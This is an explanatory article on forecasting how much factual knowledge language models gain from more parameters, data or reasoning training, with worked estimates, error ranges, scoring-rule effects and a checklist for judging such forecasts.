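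In 2026 the loss broke its trend, while two capability indices, ECI and MCI, did not. METR researchers suggest this may be because models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but a capability test may let it write thousands of tokens before it answers. A model could therefore become much better at using those tokens without predicting any single one better, or the reverse. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that received less review than its usual research.

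If the hypothesis is right, it should matter less for short factual questions. An answer such as "Michio Sugeno" takes only a few tokens, and after a little thinking, more tokens seldom help. Knowledge scores should then follow loss more closely than general capability does, as they did for GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra provides weak additional evidence. It and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general Intelligence Index, but Astra's factual accuracy was 4 points higher.

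### Other explanations for a rise in scores

These scores are hard to interpret mainly because the models' sizes are undisclosed. The SimpleQA Verified score rose from 28 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 69 percent for Gemini 3 Flash six months later. The two models share a product name but may have very different numbers of parameters. If Gemini 3 Flash is a mixture-of-experts model with many more total parameters, the jump fits the usual relation between size and knowledge. If the sizes are similar, Google found a way to store or recall far more facts per parameter. These explanations lead to opposite forecasts for the next small model, and the scores alone are not enough to choose between them.

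Changes in training data can have an equally large effect. Alibaba's Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters scored about 12 percent on SimpleQA at its release in April 2025. An updated version of the same size scored 54 percent in July, higher than Kimi K2, which has four times as many parameters. Alibaba did not explain the rise. It could have come from further training on text rich in obscure facts, like the rewritten Wikipedia pages that raised Llama 3.1 8B's score, or from training on questions similar to those in the test. A forecaster should leave such a score off the curve until the model has been tested on other rare facts, because a real gain in knowledge would show up there too.

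Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, makes compute figures misleading. Google trained Gemma 3 this way, and the estimate of 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP leaves out the compute that went into the larger model. Including it would make Gemma 3's low factual score look even worse for the compute used. The comparison with Gemma 2 27B, which Google trained without distillation, suggests that imitating a larger model does little to increase the number of facts a small one can hold.

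Developers also change several things at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. A rise in the model's factual accuracy could come from new facts, better recall or more willingness to answer. Telling these apart would require the WikiProfile method, which tests each fact in several ways.

Search can distort even an official figure. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) states that GPT-5's responses were about 45 percent less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's and, with thinking, about 80 percent less likely than o3's. OpenAI measured both figures with web search enabled, on requests typical of ChatGPT, so they describe what a user can expect from the product. On SimpleQA without search, GPT-5 with thinking scored 55 percent and o3 54 percent in OpenAI's own test, so very little of the 80 percent reduction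 can have come from additional facts in the model's parameters.

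## A worked forecast for ten times the compute

Suppose a developer has a mixture-of-experts model with 500 billion parameters, of which 25 billion are active, and trained it on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer can spend ten times as much on the next model and wants to know how much factual knowledge this will add. There are four simple ways to spend it:

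| Plan | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on parameters | 5 trillion | 250 billion | 15 trillion |
| Evenly on parameters and data | 1.58 trillion | 79 billion | 47 trillion |
| All on data | 500 billion | 25 billion | 150 trillion |
| All on reasoning training | 500 billion | 25 billion | 15 trillion |

In the reasoning plan, pretraining stays the same and the additional compute goes to reinforcement learning.

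### The effect of size

The fit in the current version of Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* is

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

The logarithm of 500 is 2.70, so the current model should score 67.1 percent on Li's questions. Multiplying the parameters by ten adds 1 to the logarithm and 15.9 points to the score. The even split multiplies the parameters by 3.16, which adds half as many points.

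Other versions of the fit show how much the choice matters:

| Fit | 500 billion | 1.58 trillion | 5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version, all models | 67 | 75 | 83 |
| Current version, mixture-of-experts models only | 67 | 75 | 82 |
| First version (0.132 + 0.147 × log₁₀) | 53 | 60 | 68 |

The first version deducted a point for each wrong answer, so its scores are about 15 points lower, but its predicted gains are almost the same. A forecaster who took the starting score from the first version and the final score from the current one would wrongly predict a gain of 30 points instead of 16.

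The forecast of 83 percent for 5 trillion parameters is less secure than the 75 percent for the even split. The largest model in the fit has 1.6 trillion parameters, about the size of the even-split model, so the 5-trillion figure extends the line to three times that size. The scores in Li's seven tiers of difficulty also show where the gain would have to come from. DeepSeek V3.2, with 671 billion parameters, lies almost exactly on the line. GPT-5.5 has an undisclosed size, but its score is the one that the line gives for about 5 trillion parameters. Both were thinking:

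| Tier | DeepSeek V3.2 (percent) | GPT-5.5 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 99 | 100 |
| 3 | 97 | 98 |
| 4 | 86 | 96 |
| 5 | 66 | 93 |
| 6 | 24 | 70 |
| 7 (hardest) | 10 | 21 |
| Average | 69 | 83 |

Three-quarters of the difference comes from tiers 5 and 6. Even perfect scores in the first five tiers would bring DeepSeek V3.2 to only 76 percent, so the rest has to come from very obscure facts. Among open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size has added only about 8 points in tier 6. GPT-5.5 scores much higher there, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many parameters it has.

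How much a user notices the improvement would depend on the tier of their questions. Someone who asks when a small museum opened would see a large difference, but either model would correctly answer a tier 3 question about the Battle of Hastings.

### The effects of data and reasoning training

Li's fit has no term for the amount of training text, so it predicts no gain if all the extra compute goes to training on more text. That effect has to be estimated separately. On a test whose questions are spread evenly over five powers of ten in frequency, ten times the text should add 10 to 20 points, and 3.16 times the text should add 5 to 10.

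These gains cannot simply be added to the scores from Li's fit. Li's questions have a different mix of common and rare facts, and if the larger models in the fit also had more training text, its slope already includes part of the effect of data. Scores at a fixed size have also hardly risen since 2023, although developers now train small models on far more text, which suggests without proving it that the effect on these questions is small. A cautious forecast would allow for anything from no gain to the full amount:

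| Plan | Score from size (percent) | Gain from size (points) | Possible further gain from data (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on parameters | 83 | 16 | None |
| Evenly on parameters and data | 75 | 8 | 0 to 10 |
| All on data | 67 | 0 | 0 to 20 |
| All on reasoning training | 67 | 0 | None |

The upper figures assume that the developer can find enough new text of the same kind and that the model has room for the additional facts. Both assumptions are doubtful for the data plan, which needs 135 trillion more tokens and adds no parameters. The parameters plan would train its model on only 3 tokens per parameter, compared with 15 or more for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, so much of the model's capacity might go unused.

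Reasoning training may help a model recall facts it has already stored. Li compared 30 models with thinking on and off. Thinking raised the scores of 18 models, and the average change across all 30 was a gain of 2.3 points. It helped most on moderately difficult questions and not at all in tier 7. OpenAI's "Pro" models, which spend more computation on each answer, scored only about 1 point higher than the ordinary versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, although the gap for GPT-5.4 was 5.5 points. These comparisons suggest that ten times the reinforcement learning is unlikely to add much factual knowledge to a model that already thinks, although they don't test this directly.

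### How large the error is

Li's 90 percent range amounts to about 8 points either way in the score, so the even split should score between 67 and 83 percent. The gain from its larger size is no bigger than that 8-point margin.

The error on the gain is larger still if both scores come from the line, because each can miss. If the two errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, they combine to 8 × √2, or about 11 points:

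| Plan | Expected gain from size | 90 percent range | Chance that the larger model scores lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly on parameters and data | 8 | −3 to 19 | About 1 in 8 |
| All on parameters | 16 | 5 to 27 | About 1 in 90 |

The developer can reduce this error by testing the current model first. If it scores 72 percent instead of 67, the forecast for the even split becomes 80 percent. This works only if whatever put the current model above the line also applies to the next one. DeepSeek's models show that it may not. DeepSeek-V3 was close to the line, but the later V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, scored 74.8 percent, almost 12 points above the line. That is as high as the line predicts for the even-split model, which has more than five times as many parameters.

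Changes in post-training can affect scores more than any of the four plans. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6 percent on Li's questions, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1 percent. In tier 5, the newer model declined to answer 85 percent of the questions and the older one 15 percent. Most of the 21.5-point drop therefore probably comes from declining to answer, not from lost knowledge. Thinking has a small effect on average, but it can change a single model's score by a similar amount. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 17.3 points and lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 11.0.

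### How the scoring rule changes the slope

The forecast also depends on what the test does with wrong answers. Li's paper now reports the fit under several rules. From these figures it is possible to work out the gain from the even split and the 90 percent range for a single score:

| Deduction for a wrong answer | Negative tier scores | Points per tenfold increase in size | Gain from the even split | Range either way |
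|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cannot occur | 15.9 | 8 | 8 |
| Half a point | Raised to zero | 16.6 | 8 | 7 |
| Half a point | Left negative | 22.7 | 11 | 12 |
| 1 point | Raised to zero | 16.5 | 8 | 7 |
| 1 point | Left negative | 29.5 | 15 | 21 |
| 2 points | Left negative | 43.2 | 22 | 43 |

With a 1-point deduction, leaving negative scores as they are almost doubles the slope, from 16.5 to 29.5 points. The models and their answers are the same in both rows. The slope is steeper mainly because wrong guesses pull the small models' scores down further.

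A developer who used the steeper slope would expect 15 points from the even split instead of 8, but the model would not have learned any more facts. The 15-point forecast is also less reliable, because the range grows faster than the gain. Developers differ in how often their models guess, and a heavy penalty magnifies the effect of those differences on scores.

### Whether knowledge is a separate dimension

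Many forecasters predict general capability and assume that factual knowledge will rise with it. Whether that is reasonable depends on how strongly scores on different tests correlate.

Models' scores on different tests are quite closely correlated. Epoch AI compared 17 tests and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, with 0.79 for tests of the same kind and 0.68 for tests of different kinds. Part of this correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so tests with results from a long period correlate more strongly than they would among current models.

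Researchers use principal component analysis to look for separate abilities in models' test scores. It finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that three components accounted for about 97 percent of the variation, and called them general capability, reasoning and programming. Within each model family, the components rose linearly with the logarithm of compute.

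None of the three is called knowledge, but this does not show that knowledge is inseparable from the rest. Suppose there are eleven tests whose scores vary by the same amount. Ten measure reasoning and agree perfectly, and one measures factual knowledge and is unrelated to the others. Reasoning then accounts for 91 percent of the variation and factual knowledge for 9 percent. Knowledge has a small share only because one test in eleven measures it, and it would have no share if that test were left out.

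This problem affects Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a similar analysis of newer models. Its main component accounts for about half of the variation, and none of the twelve tests with the largest weights is a closed-book test of facts. The closest is GPQA Diamond, which mixes knowledge with reasoning. The next component is only borderline significant. Models with high scores on it are good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and the hardest mathematics, and Anthropic's Claude models score highest. Many models lacked scores on some tests, and Epoch AI filled these in from similar models, which may have made the models look more alike than they are.

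Another attempt in 2026 extended the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, to four abilities. It still put scientific knowledge on the same axis as scientific reasoning and research mathematics. Only 6 percent of the combinations of model and test had a score, and the calculation gave no single answer until the researchers added assumptions about which models and people should do better. These results are therefore weak evidence about how many abilities there are.

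Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that model size affects scores so strongly that the main component may largely measure size. Large models tend to both know more facts and reason better, so the two abilities are correlated even if improving one does nothing for the other. Kearns therefore built a statistical model in which size affects several abilities, and these abilities affect the scores, with some measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard of open models, it predicted scores on tests left out of the fit better than Ruan and colleagues' method did.

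Once size is taken into account, knowledge does look different from reasoning. Li's figures for the published scores of open-weight models show the difference:

| Test | Models | Variation explained by size (percent) | Change per month at a fixed size (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 10 | 90 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | 30 | 71 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 25 | 69 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 52 | 1.99 |

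On tests that depend more on reasoning, model size explains less of the variation in scores, and scores rise faster over time among models of the same size. This pattern is better evidence that knowledge is separate from reasoning than any of the component analyses, because it shows that developers have improved reasoning a great deal without improving recall nearly as much.

Epoch AI suggests that scores on different tests may rise together either because they depend on a single underlying ability or because developers work on many separate abilities at once. For factual knowledge, the two generations of Gemma with 27 billion parameters support the second explanation, since mathematics scores improved by 33 points between them and factual scores by less than 1. A forecaster can therefore expect knowledge to keep rising with general capability only as long as developers keep paying for larger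 models or better factual text.

### What a single index hides

The Epoch Capabilities Index is useful for comparing models over long periods, because it can continue when individual tests become too easy. Epoch AI relates a model's index value to its expected score on each test with an S-shaped curve. In its simplest form, this is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d)))

where C is the model's index value, d the difficulty of the test and a the steepness of its curve. On an invented test with d = 150 and a = 0.1, a model at 140 would score 27 percent, one at 150 would score 50 percent, and one at 160 would score 73 percent. The scale has no maximum. Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150, and warns that a highly specialized model can have a low value despite being very capable in its own field.

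The index gives each model one value for C, so two models with the same value have the same expected score on every test. Real models differ. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, calculated separate values for two subjects:

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | Below 170 | 167 |

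Someone who chose a model for programming by its overall index value would have picked the weaker one. A high value also does not guarantee that a model can do a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest index values, met the standard the organization expects of an employee.

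The index is especially hard to convert into factual knowledge. According to Epoch AI, the best value has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. Much of the recent rise therefore comes from a kind of training that adds few facts. For each point gained on Anthropic's similar index, AECI, SimpleQA scores rose by half a point from GPT-4o to o3, but by 2.4 points from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, which had much more pretraining. A forecast rise of 10 index points could therefore mean 5 or 24 more points on SimpleQA, depending on how the developer achieves it.

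Including a factual test in the index does not solve the problem. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index includes one, AA-Omniscience, with a weight of 10 percent for accuracy and 5 percent for avoiding false answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on September 9 that GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on the index, 6 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol. If the same weights applied then, Astra's 4-point gain in factual accuracy contributed 0.4 of those points, its lower hallucination rate contributed about 2, and other tests contributed the remaining 3.5 or so. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, Astra did worse than its predecessor.

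A model's index score also depends on the version of the index. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists a score of 61 for the same model on version 4.1.1, which combined nine tests. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same score when Astra came out, so a 6-point lead appeared within days without any announced change to either model. The most likely reason is a change in the tests, since the September 9 results use a newer version of at least one.

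### Which forecasts depend on stored facts

A forecast of stored knowledge matters most when a model has to answer without looking anything up, for example on a phone without a connection, or in a product where searching would take too long or would send private information outside the company. It also matters when the user does not know what to search for. A doctor who describes a set of symptoms may need the model to name a rare disease before either of them can look it up.

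Stored facts matter less when the question names the thing to look up and a reliable document contains the answer. With search, the small Llama 3.1 8B answered 74 percent of SimpleQA questions correctly, more than GPT-4.5 did from memory. A developer who mainly wants correct answers to such questions would gain more from a search tool than from any of the four plans. For mathematics and programming, a forecast of reasoning ability is usually more useful than a forecast of factual knowledge, because the model can often work out or test an answer.

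Search helps only if the product uses it when needed, and a model that is confident in a wrong answer may not search. Models often get founding years wrong because almost any year in the right period looks plausible. Li found that 37 to 47 percent of answers were wrong on some groups of founding-year questions, compared with less than 1 percent for capitals.

A company that cares about particular facts also has to forecast a model's accuracy on those facts, even when the subject is famous. For subjects with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models in Li's test gave the right name 73 percent of the time but the right founding year only 47 percent of the time. Many texts mention a famous bridge without giving its opening date.

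### A checklist for judging a forecast

- **The test.** The forecast should name the test, its version and its scoring rule, and use the same thinking and search settings for every model.
- **The facts.** A gain on obscure questions does not carry over to common ones, or the other way round. The forecast should state how rare the facts are.
- **The spending plan.** "Ten times the compute" is not enough. Look for total parameters, active parameters and training tokens, and for the effect of each.
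- **The range.** Compare the expected gain with its error. A forecast of 75 percent, plus or minus 8 points, is weak evidence of progress from 67.
- **The record.** Check whether the same method would have predicted the largest existing model from smaller ones, and how far beyond that model the forecast now extends.
- **Guessing.** Accuracy and hallucination rate need separate forecasts, because a change in how often the model declines to answer can move the score by 20 points.
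- **The starting measure.** If the forecast begins with loss or a general index, ask which models the forecaster used to convert it into a factual score, and whether their training resembled the planned model's.
- **The use.** If the finished product will search for its answers, test it with search before paying for more parameters.
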